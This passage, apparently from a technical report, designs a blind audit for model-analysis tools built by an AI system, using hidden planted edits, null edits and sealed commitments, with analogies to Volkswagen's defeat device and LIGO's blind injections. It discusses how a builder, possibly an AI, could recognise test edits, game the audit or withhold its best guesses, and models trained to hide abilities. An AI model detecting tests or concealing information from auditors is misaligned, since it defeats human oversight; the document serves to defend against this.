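Houston's analysts knew that the programme existed but not which cases were mock ones. Realistic details, including paperwork and packaging, kept the mock cases hidden. For an auditor, the equivalent details are file names and formats.

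The comparison with software fails because a realistic sample only has to fool a busy person once, whereas a program can compare every weight in a model with a stored copy, as carefully on the thousandth model as on the first. An analyst who notices something odd about a mock case may spoil only that test, but if a builder finds a trace that all the auditor's edits share, every copy of its tool can use it.

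### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's cheating is a much closer match for a rigged analysis tool, because software recognized the test. US regulators tested the emissions of its diesel cars on dynamometers, which are like treadmills for cars. The engine software checked the speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and other factors to detect when a test was under way, as Daly and Krisher (2015) reported in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*. It then turned on pollution controls that it kept off on the road.

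The California Air Resources Board reported in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* that the Volkswagen cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard in normal driving. About 500,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen said 11 million had it worldwide.

The scheme ran from the 2009 model year until 2015. Carmakers had to check vehicles after production, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory, some of which it chose at random. Neither check revealed the problem. Choosing cars at random didn't help because the software could detect laboratory tests in any car that had it.

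Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on real roads. Their measurements showed that the laboratory results were misleading, but didn't immediately reveal why. Regulators confronted Volkswagen with the results in May 2014, and the company recalled cars later that year, but this didn't improve emissions much. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, under pressure from regulators who had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models for sale.

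On 25 September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), that it might test any vehicle using "driving cycles and conditions that may reasonably be expected" in normal use, in addition to the standard cycles. A driving cycle is a set pattern of speeds and stops. The letter didn't specify the additional cycles, so a manufacturer couldn't program a car to recognize them in advance.

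Undisclosed cycles work well against software that has memorized the standard cycles, but less well against software that detects the laboratory itself. A car on a dynamometer can follow an unfamiliar pattern of speeds, but its steering wheel stays still, and software can detect that. The university's test avoided this clue because the driving was ordinary road use, and it exposed Volkswagen mainly because it was realistic. Similarly, choosing a new fact for each edit doesn't help if the edits all leave the same mark on the weights.

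The letter also reminded manufacturers that they had to supply production vehicles on request. An auditor needs an equivalent rule, because a builder could submit a good tool for testing and deliver a different one. The people who rely on the tool should run the exact file the auditor tested.

The researchers could measure a car's exhaust directly on any road. An auditor can't check an analysis tool's reports on ordinary models as directly, and so has to plant changes that the tool may recognize.

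### A secret signal in gravitational-wave data

Physicists searching for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space-time, had a similar problem. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one directly. The scientists who ran the LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy wanted to test their whole search, including the human decisions, so their analysts agreed in advance that a few chosen colleagues could secretly add fake signals to the data. According to LIGO's account, the colleagues might add none, one or several, and the answer would stay in a sealed envelope until the search was complete.

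On 16 September 2010, a strong fake signal appeared that looked like two black holes or neutron stars spiralling together. Scientists at the detectors noticed it within minutes. They knew it might be fake but treated it as real, and asked partners to point telescopes at the part of the sky it seemed to come from. Teams spent months looking for other explanations, and estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence only about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee reviewed the work, and the vote to accept it was unanimous. They learned that the signal was fake only when they opened the envelope on 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room and another 100 watching by video.

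According to a later talk, LIGO (2017), the possibility of a fake countered confirmation bias by giving everyone a reason to doubt what they already believed. GWOSC's public list of test signals from that run, *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, gives six times for blind signals and rehearsals for them, ending with the September signal.

The analysts found the signal but got some of its details wrong. They thought it came from two black holes, but the fake represented a neutron star and a black hole. They also placed it in the wrong part of the sky. These errors arose because the people who made the fake had used old software with an outdated model of the signal and a sign error for one detector. After the analysts allowed for these mistakes, they recovered the right values. When a tool seems to describe an edit incorrectly, an auditor should likewise recheck the edit before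 blaming the tool.

The analysts knew that tests were possible, but nobody had told them whether this was one, and they couldn't tell from the signal. It helped that they were honest and wanted to know whether their methods worked. They also couldn't compare the data with a version that lacked the signal, because the detectors' noise is always changing and nobody could record the same minutes again. By contrast, a tool that has a copy of the starting model can compare the edited model with it.

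## Designing a hidden set of edits

Suppose an auditor at an AI company can afford to make 120 edited models. An AI system has built a tool that examines a model and lists up to five habits the model picked up in training, and the company wants to run it on every new version of its chatbot. Unlike an introspection adapter, the tool needs no training on the model it examines, so the auditor can test it on an unreleased model that the builder has never had. The auditor could divide the 120 models like this:

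| Set | How the models learn | Planted behaviours | Null edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Conversations that show the behaviour; documents that describe it | 16 | 4 |
| Hidden | Pairs of better and worse answers; conversations, then training to deny the behaviour; reinforcement learning | 24 | 6 |
| Reserved | Imitating another model; examples mixed into an ordinary training job; a method the auditor has never published | 36 | 12 |
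| Teachers for the imitators | Pairs of better and worse answers | 12 | none |
| Spares | Any | 10 | none |

The builder receives the disclosed models with their answers. These models are edited versions of a public model, because practice edits of the unreleased model would give the builder a close copy of it. The hidden models test each version of the tool that the builder submits, and the reserved models test only the version that people will use.

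Mixing examples into a training job the company already planned to run probably gives the most realistic edits, since they show the effects of ordinary training. The imitators' teachers start from a different base model than the imitators do. Szablewski and colleagues took the same precaution, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can also absorb the teacher's other traits.

Testing on six families from which the builder has no edits gives only a loose guarantee. If the builder submits one version and it passes on all six, that version could still fail on up to 39% of new families, or up to 49% if the auditor allows three attempts.

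### Drawing the edits

Each edit starts as a recipe that names a family, a behaviour and a strength. For example, a recipe might raise how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, from 10% to about 50%. This trait already varies among ordinary models. About a third of the recipes should cover whatever the auditor would most regret missing, such as signs that a model games its own training. That gives 20 hidden and reserved edits in this category. Even if the tool passes on all 20, the test can only show that its failure rate in this category is at most 14%.

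The auditor writes several hundred recipes, waits until the builder hands over the tool, and then draws from each family at random.

To vary the strength, the auditor can blend an edited model with the original. Wang and colleagues do this with a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

W = (1 − q) × original + q × edited.

The behaviour doesn't fade in proportion to q, so the auditor has to measure every blend. In one of their models, the behaviour was as common at q = 0.8 as at full strength, but fell below their threshold at 0.6 and lower.

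### Null edits and ordinary fine-tunes

A null edit should use the same training procedure as a real edit but teach the model no new behavior. If the real edit trains on conversations, the auditor trains the null model on its own answers to ordinary questions. If it trains on pairs of answers, the auditor picks the "better" answer in each pair at random. If it trains the model to imitate an edited teacher, the null model imitates an unedited one. A working tool will list the same habits as it did before the null edit, while a tool that reacts to traces of the training procedure will report habits the model doesn't have.

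Null edits can have side effects too, even when their training data is harmless, so the auditor has to test for them before counting a reported change as an error. The tool's reports may also vary from run to run, so the auditor should run it several times on the starting model to find out how much variation to ignore. Szablewski and colleagues scored outputs about one behaviour against the answer for a different one, which is another control an auditor could use. If many reports match the wrong answer, the grading is too lenient.

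Shuffling a model's neurons takes almost no compute, so the auditor can add many of these null edits. They detect a problem only in tools that depend on the order of the weights.

Ordinary fine-tunes also take no extra work to make, because colleagues have already made them for other projects. Suppose the auditor collects 60. Nobody knows all the habits of these models, so the auditor can't score the tool's reports on them. But before the test, the auditor can train classifiers to distinguish them from the edited models. If a classifier does this easily, the tool might too, and the recipes need changing. During the test, the auditor mixes the ordinary models in with the edited ones. A tool needs a closer look if it takes much longer on edited models or finds nothing in nearly every ordinary one.

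### Checking each edit before use

Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier studies that planted behaviours in models. All 11 measured whether the behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold a normal conversation. They recommend three kinds of check.

| Check | What to measure | For the model that gives in to objections |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is installed | How often it appears with its trigger and without | It drops correct answers when a user objects, and keeps them otherwise |
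| Abilities are kept | Tests of general knowledge and conversation | It scores about as well as before |
| Outputs stay natural | Whether a judge can tell its written reasoning from the original model's, and whether its activations on unrelated text reveal the behaviour | The judge does little better than chance, and the activations suggest nothing about objections |

A model that drops correct answers whether or not anyone objects has become unreliable, not more likely to give in to objections. A tool that reported unreliability would be right, even though it contradicted the auditor's answer key.

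Wang and colleagues also tested whether these checks predict how well tools work. They used 80 published models that had learned a secret rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The models' conversation scores were 86% of the original model's, and their natural reasoning score was only 47%. Retraining them on pairs of answers repaired much of the damage. The logit lens's ability to reveal the rule tended to improve most in the models whose knowledge and conversation had recovered most. Changes in the checks accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that improvement.

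They then made 163 models with a hidden bias in medical decisions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. The Jacobian lens tended to reveal more of the race bias in models that had kept more medical skill (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models that conversed better (−0.40). So repairing an edit may make it easier or harder to find. These are only correlations, but the auditor has reason to reject damaged models anyway, because they don't resemble the ones people will use the tool on.

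The advice to mix unrelated data into the training can have a drawback. In the same experiments, adding chat data made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning was written as bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

Wang and colleagues compare each edited model with its original, but ordinary fine-tuning changes a model too. An auditor should compare the edited models with the 60 ordinary fine-tunes, and aim for edits that change the original about as much as those fine-tunes do.

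Szablewski and colleagues also found that the behaviours turned up in an average of 0.14% of responses to unrelated prompts. They then gave samples of each model's writing to an investigator who didn't know the behaviour, and set aside one group of models because the investigator guessed the behaviour too often. If anyone can spot a behaviour by chatting with a model, a correct report doesn't show that the tool read anything inside the model.

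The test as a whole also needs checking. *EnvOS* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents that operate computers, describes running deliberately limited programs through each test to confirm that the test exposes them. An auditor could do this with a fake tool that reports the same five common habits for every model. *EnvOS* also treats a check that nobody could complete as an error rather than a pass.

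The auditor has to set the thresholds before the draw and finish the checks before running the tool. Otherwise they could discard the edits that the tool got wrong. When an edit fails a check, the auditor replaces it with the next of the ten spare recipes in the random order.

### When the answer key is wrong

An edit can pass all these checks and still have a wrong answer key, most clearly when the edit changes a fact. Holmov and colleagues restored original facts by removing some of the edited weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, restored them without changing the weights. They trained a string of 16 artificial input tokens on 1,000 edited facts and put it in front of questions about 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, the model's top answer returned to the pre-edit one 80% of the time. A version made of ordinary text worked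 49% of the time. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls this problem superficial editing and traces it to particular attention heads.

The auditor can therefore try to recover the old fact from each edited model. If the auditor recovers Sibelius, a report that lists *Finlandia* under both composers should pass.

Keys for hidden abilities can be wrong in the opposite direction. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained to hide their ability to find difficult vulnerabilities. None fully kept the ability, partly because even the original model couldn't find those vulnerabilities reliably. An accurate tool might report that such a model had no hidden ability, and an auditor who trusted the key would mark that report wrong.

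An edit can also change a model's behavior in ways the auditor didn't intend. For example, training a model to give in to objections might make it flatter users in general. If the tool reports flattery, the auditor should test the edited model for it before counting the report as an error. The person who runs that test shouldn't know which result would improve the tool's score.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

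*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives auditors good reason to leave the location of the changed weights out of the answer key, even though they know it.

Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to estimate where GPT-J carries each of 652 facts. In causal tracing, the researcher adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers where this does most to bring back the right answer presumably carry the fact. Hase and colleagues also used ROME to edit each fact at several layers.

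Tracing where a model stores a fact did little to predict which edits succeeded, so edits don't seem to work best where the fact is stored. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from another, so finding a fact is a different problem from changing it.

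In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) got a similar result for truthfulness. They edited 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen because classifiers detected signs of truthfulness in them. This worked about as well as training that wasn't limited to those heads. But editing 16 random heads often worked just as well, as did editing a single randomly chosen head in 5 of 24 tries.

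A tool may be right even if it reports a different location from the auditor's. The answer key should therefore cover only what the model learned, unless the tool's job is to report which weights differ between two models.

### Running the tool and releasing a result

The test itself then has six steps:

1. The builder submits the tool as a single file. The auditor records its hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.
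2. The auditor draws the recipes, makes the edits and checks them.
3. The auditor removes file names, dates and similar clues, and puts the starting model, edited models, null edits and ordinary fine-tunes in random order.
4. A fresh copy of the tool examines each model within a time limit, with no network connection and no memory of the other models. It may return only a list of up to five habits.
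5. Graders compare each list with the answer key and with the list for the starting model.
6. The auditor tells the builder whether the tool passed the hidden set as a whole, and nothing else.

The builder has to submit first because a company that knows the test data in advance can make a model that scores over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh data, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents, has similar rules for its private test set. The researchers fix the versions of the data, code and judging model, and release only overall scores. They won't test a system unless its operator can adequately promise not to keep the data.

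An outside auditor would need access to the company's unreleased model and might not want to show the company the edits. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a system that uses encrypted computer memory to hide a test set from a model's developer and the model's weights from the testers. The system's first live trial was a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a private safety benchmark.

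A pass in a reserved family could mean reading at least 10 of 12 edits correctly. A tool that correctly reads 95% of the edits in every family would pass all three reserved families 94% of the time, while one that reads half of them would pass any given family only 2% of the time. No tool described so far would probably pass in several unfamiliar families. If the company plans to approve releases based only on the tool's reports, failing this test is a reason not to use the tool. If people will check everything it reports, the auditor could accept a lower threshold.

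A builder whose tool fails the hidden set can go back to the disclosed edits and try again, up to three attempts in total. After a pass or a third failure, the auditor retires the hidden set and gives it to the builder as practice. The auditor uses the reserved set for one verdict and then retires it too. The next tool will need new reserved families, and supplying them may be the most work in maintaining the scheme.

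### Publishing the method or hiding it

An auditor could publish every family of edits and every check, and hide only the random draw, just as cryptographers publish their ciphers and keep only the keys secret. Outsiders could then find faulty edits, wrong answer keys and missing families that an auditor working in private might never notice. If a builder prepares for a published family by making the tool read those edits properly, the tool has improved. A test that depends on a secret method will stop working after one leak or a good guess.

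One reason to hide the families too is that there may be only a few dozen good ways to edit a model, whereas a cipher has an astronomical number of keys. A builder that knows the list can write a routine for each family, learn the marks it leaves and ignore every other kind of change. The auditor also can't take the list back after publishing it.

The US Federal Reserve has had much the same argument about its stress tests, which estimate whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, recommended publishing the models behind the tests and inviting comments on each year's scenarios. They expected academics, analysts and banks to suggest improvements, and the public to have more confidence that the tests were fair. They accepted that banks might all rely on the same models, and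 that changes might come too slowly while risks built up.

Barr (2025), a Fed governor, opposed the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. Barr predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models understated and make temporary changes to look safer during the test, and that the models would fall behind as banks invented new products. GARP (2026) quotes Barr as comparing the disclosures to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". The board adopted the changes by six votes to one in September 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

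The vote doesn't settle the question for analysis tools. Part of the case for openness was that banks need to plan around the rules that set their capital, and an AI builder has no such need. *Closed-Source Evaluations*, a forum post, argues for much more secrecy than Barr did. It proposes giving interpretability tools only to trusted evaluators, who would tell AI companies that a model had failed but not why. One commenter doubts that evaluators have enough power over the companies to do this.

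For a careless builder, outside criticism of the edits is probably worth more than surprise. But if the builder seeks a high score or conceals something, the auditor needs some families of edits that the builder can't prepare for. To allow for both cases, the auditor under the plan for 120 models publishes the disclosed families at the start, the hidden ones when it retires them and the reserved ones after the decision. This delay means outsiders may find a mistake only after people have started to rely on the tool.

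### Sealed commitments

Delay also means that outsiders have to trust the auditor, who could change the answer keys afterwards or choose edits that favour a particular tool. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a system that solves part of this problem. They designed it for people who hold private data and want to prove that they published a random sample of it. An auditor could use it like this:

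1. Put each recipe and its answer in a file, and compute a hash of the file combined with a long random number, called a salt. Without the salt, a builder could hash likely recipes until one matched.
2. Sign the list of hashes and register it with several independent servers. The list reveals how many recipes there are but not their contents.
3. Wait for a public random number. A network of organisations publishes one every three seconds, and the system uses a number that doesn't exist yet when the auditor registers the list.
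4. Use that number to choose the recipes.
5. After the decision, publish the chosen recipes with their salts, so that anyone can recompute the hashes and repeat the draw.

This proves that the auditor wrote the recipes before the draw and chose the ones the draw specified, but not that the list was any good, because a random sample from 300 easy recipes contains only easy recipes.

An auditor could also seal several lists and use whichever gave the most convenient draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if ten of 1,000 items are bad and a tenth must be revealed, a single draw misses all the bad items 35% of the time. With five secret attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one draw misses them all. To prevent this, everyone agrees on a name for the list in advance, and the servers refuse a second list under the same name.

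Outsiders could also inspect some edits before the test. If 8 of the 78 hidden and reserved models had wrong answer keys, inspecting 8 models at random would find at least one wrong key about 60% of the time. The auditor would then have to replace the inspected edits or trust the inspectors to keep them secret.

### Who may know the edits

The auditor should tell as few people as possible about the planned edits. One person can choose the families while others make the edits, and the graders need the answers only after the tool has run. The plans also shouldn't be stored on the company's shared systems, because AI systems used there may read its documents, messages and code.

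Making this many edits takes a lot of writing, so the auditor will want help from an AI system. That system may have ideas similar to the builder's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Both papers compared answers to test questions, and inventing test edits is a different task, but Anthropic's research agents also tended to have similar ideas.

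If the designer and the builder think alike, the builder may guess the families of edits without any leak. To test for this, the auditor can ask many fresh copies of the builder's model to design such an audit without describing the real one to them. Any family they propose repeatedly belongs in the disclosed set. This test works less well if the builder is concealing something, because it could withhold its best guesses.

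Asking more copies of the same model won't reveal a blind spot that the designer and the builder share. The auditor needs ideas from other sources to find it, such as records of real training runs that went wrong.

Using a model from another developer should help somewhat, but people should still choose the families and draw the targets at random. The AI system can then write training examples for one recipe at a time, on an isolated computer and with no information about the rest of the audit. The tool may still recognize the system's writing style, particularly if the same model built the tool. The auditor should therefore have the system write the training data for the null edits too, so that its style doesn't distinguish the real edits from the null ones.
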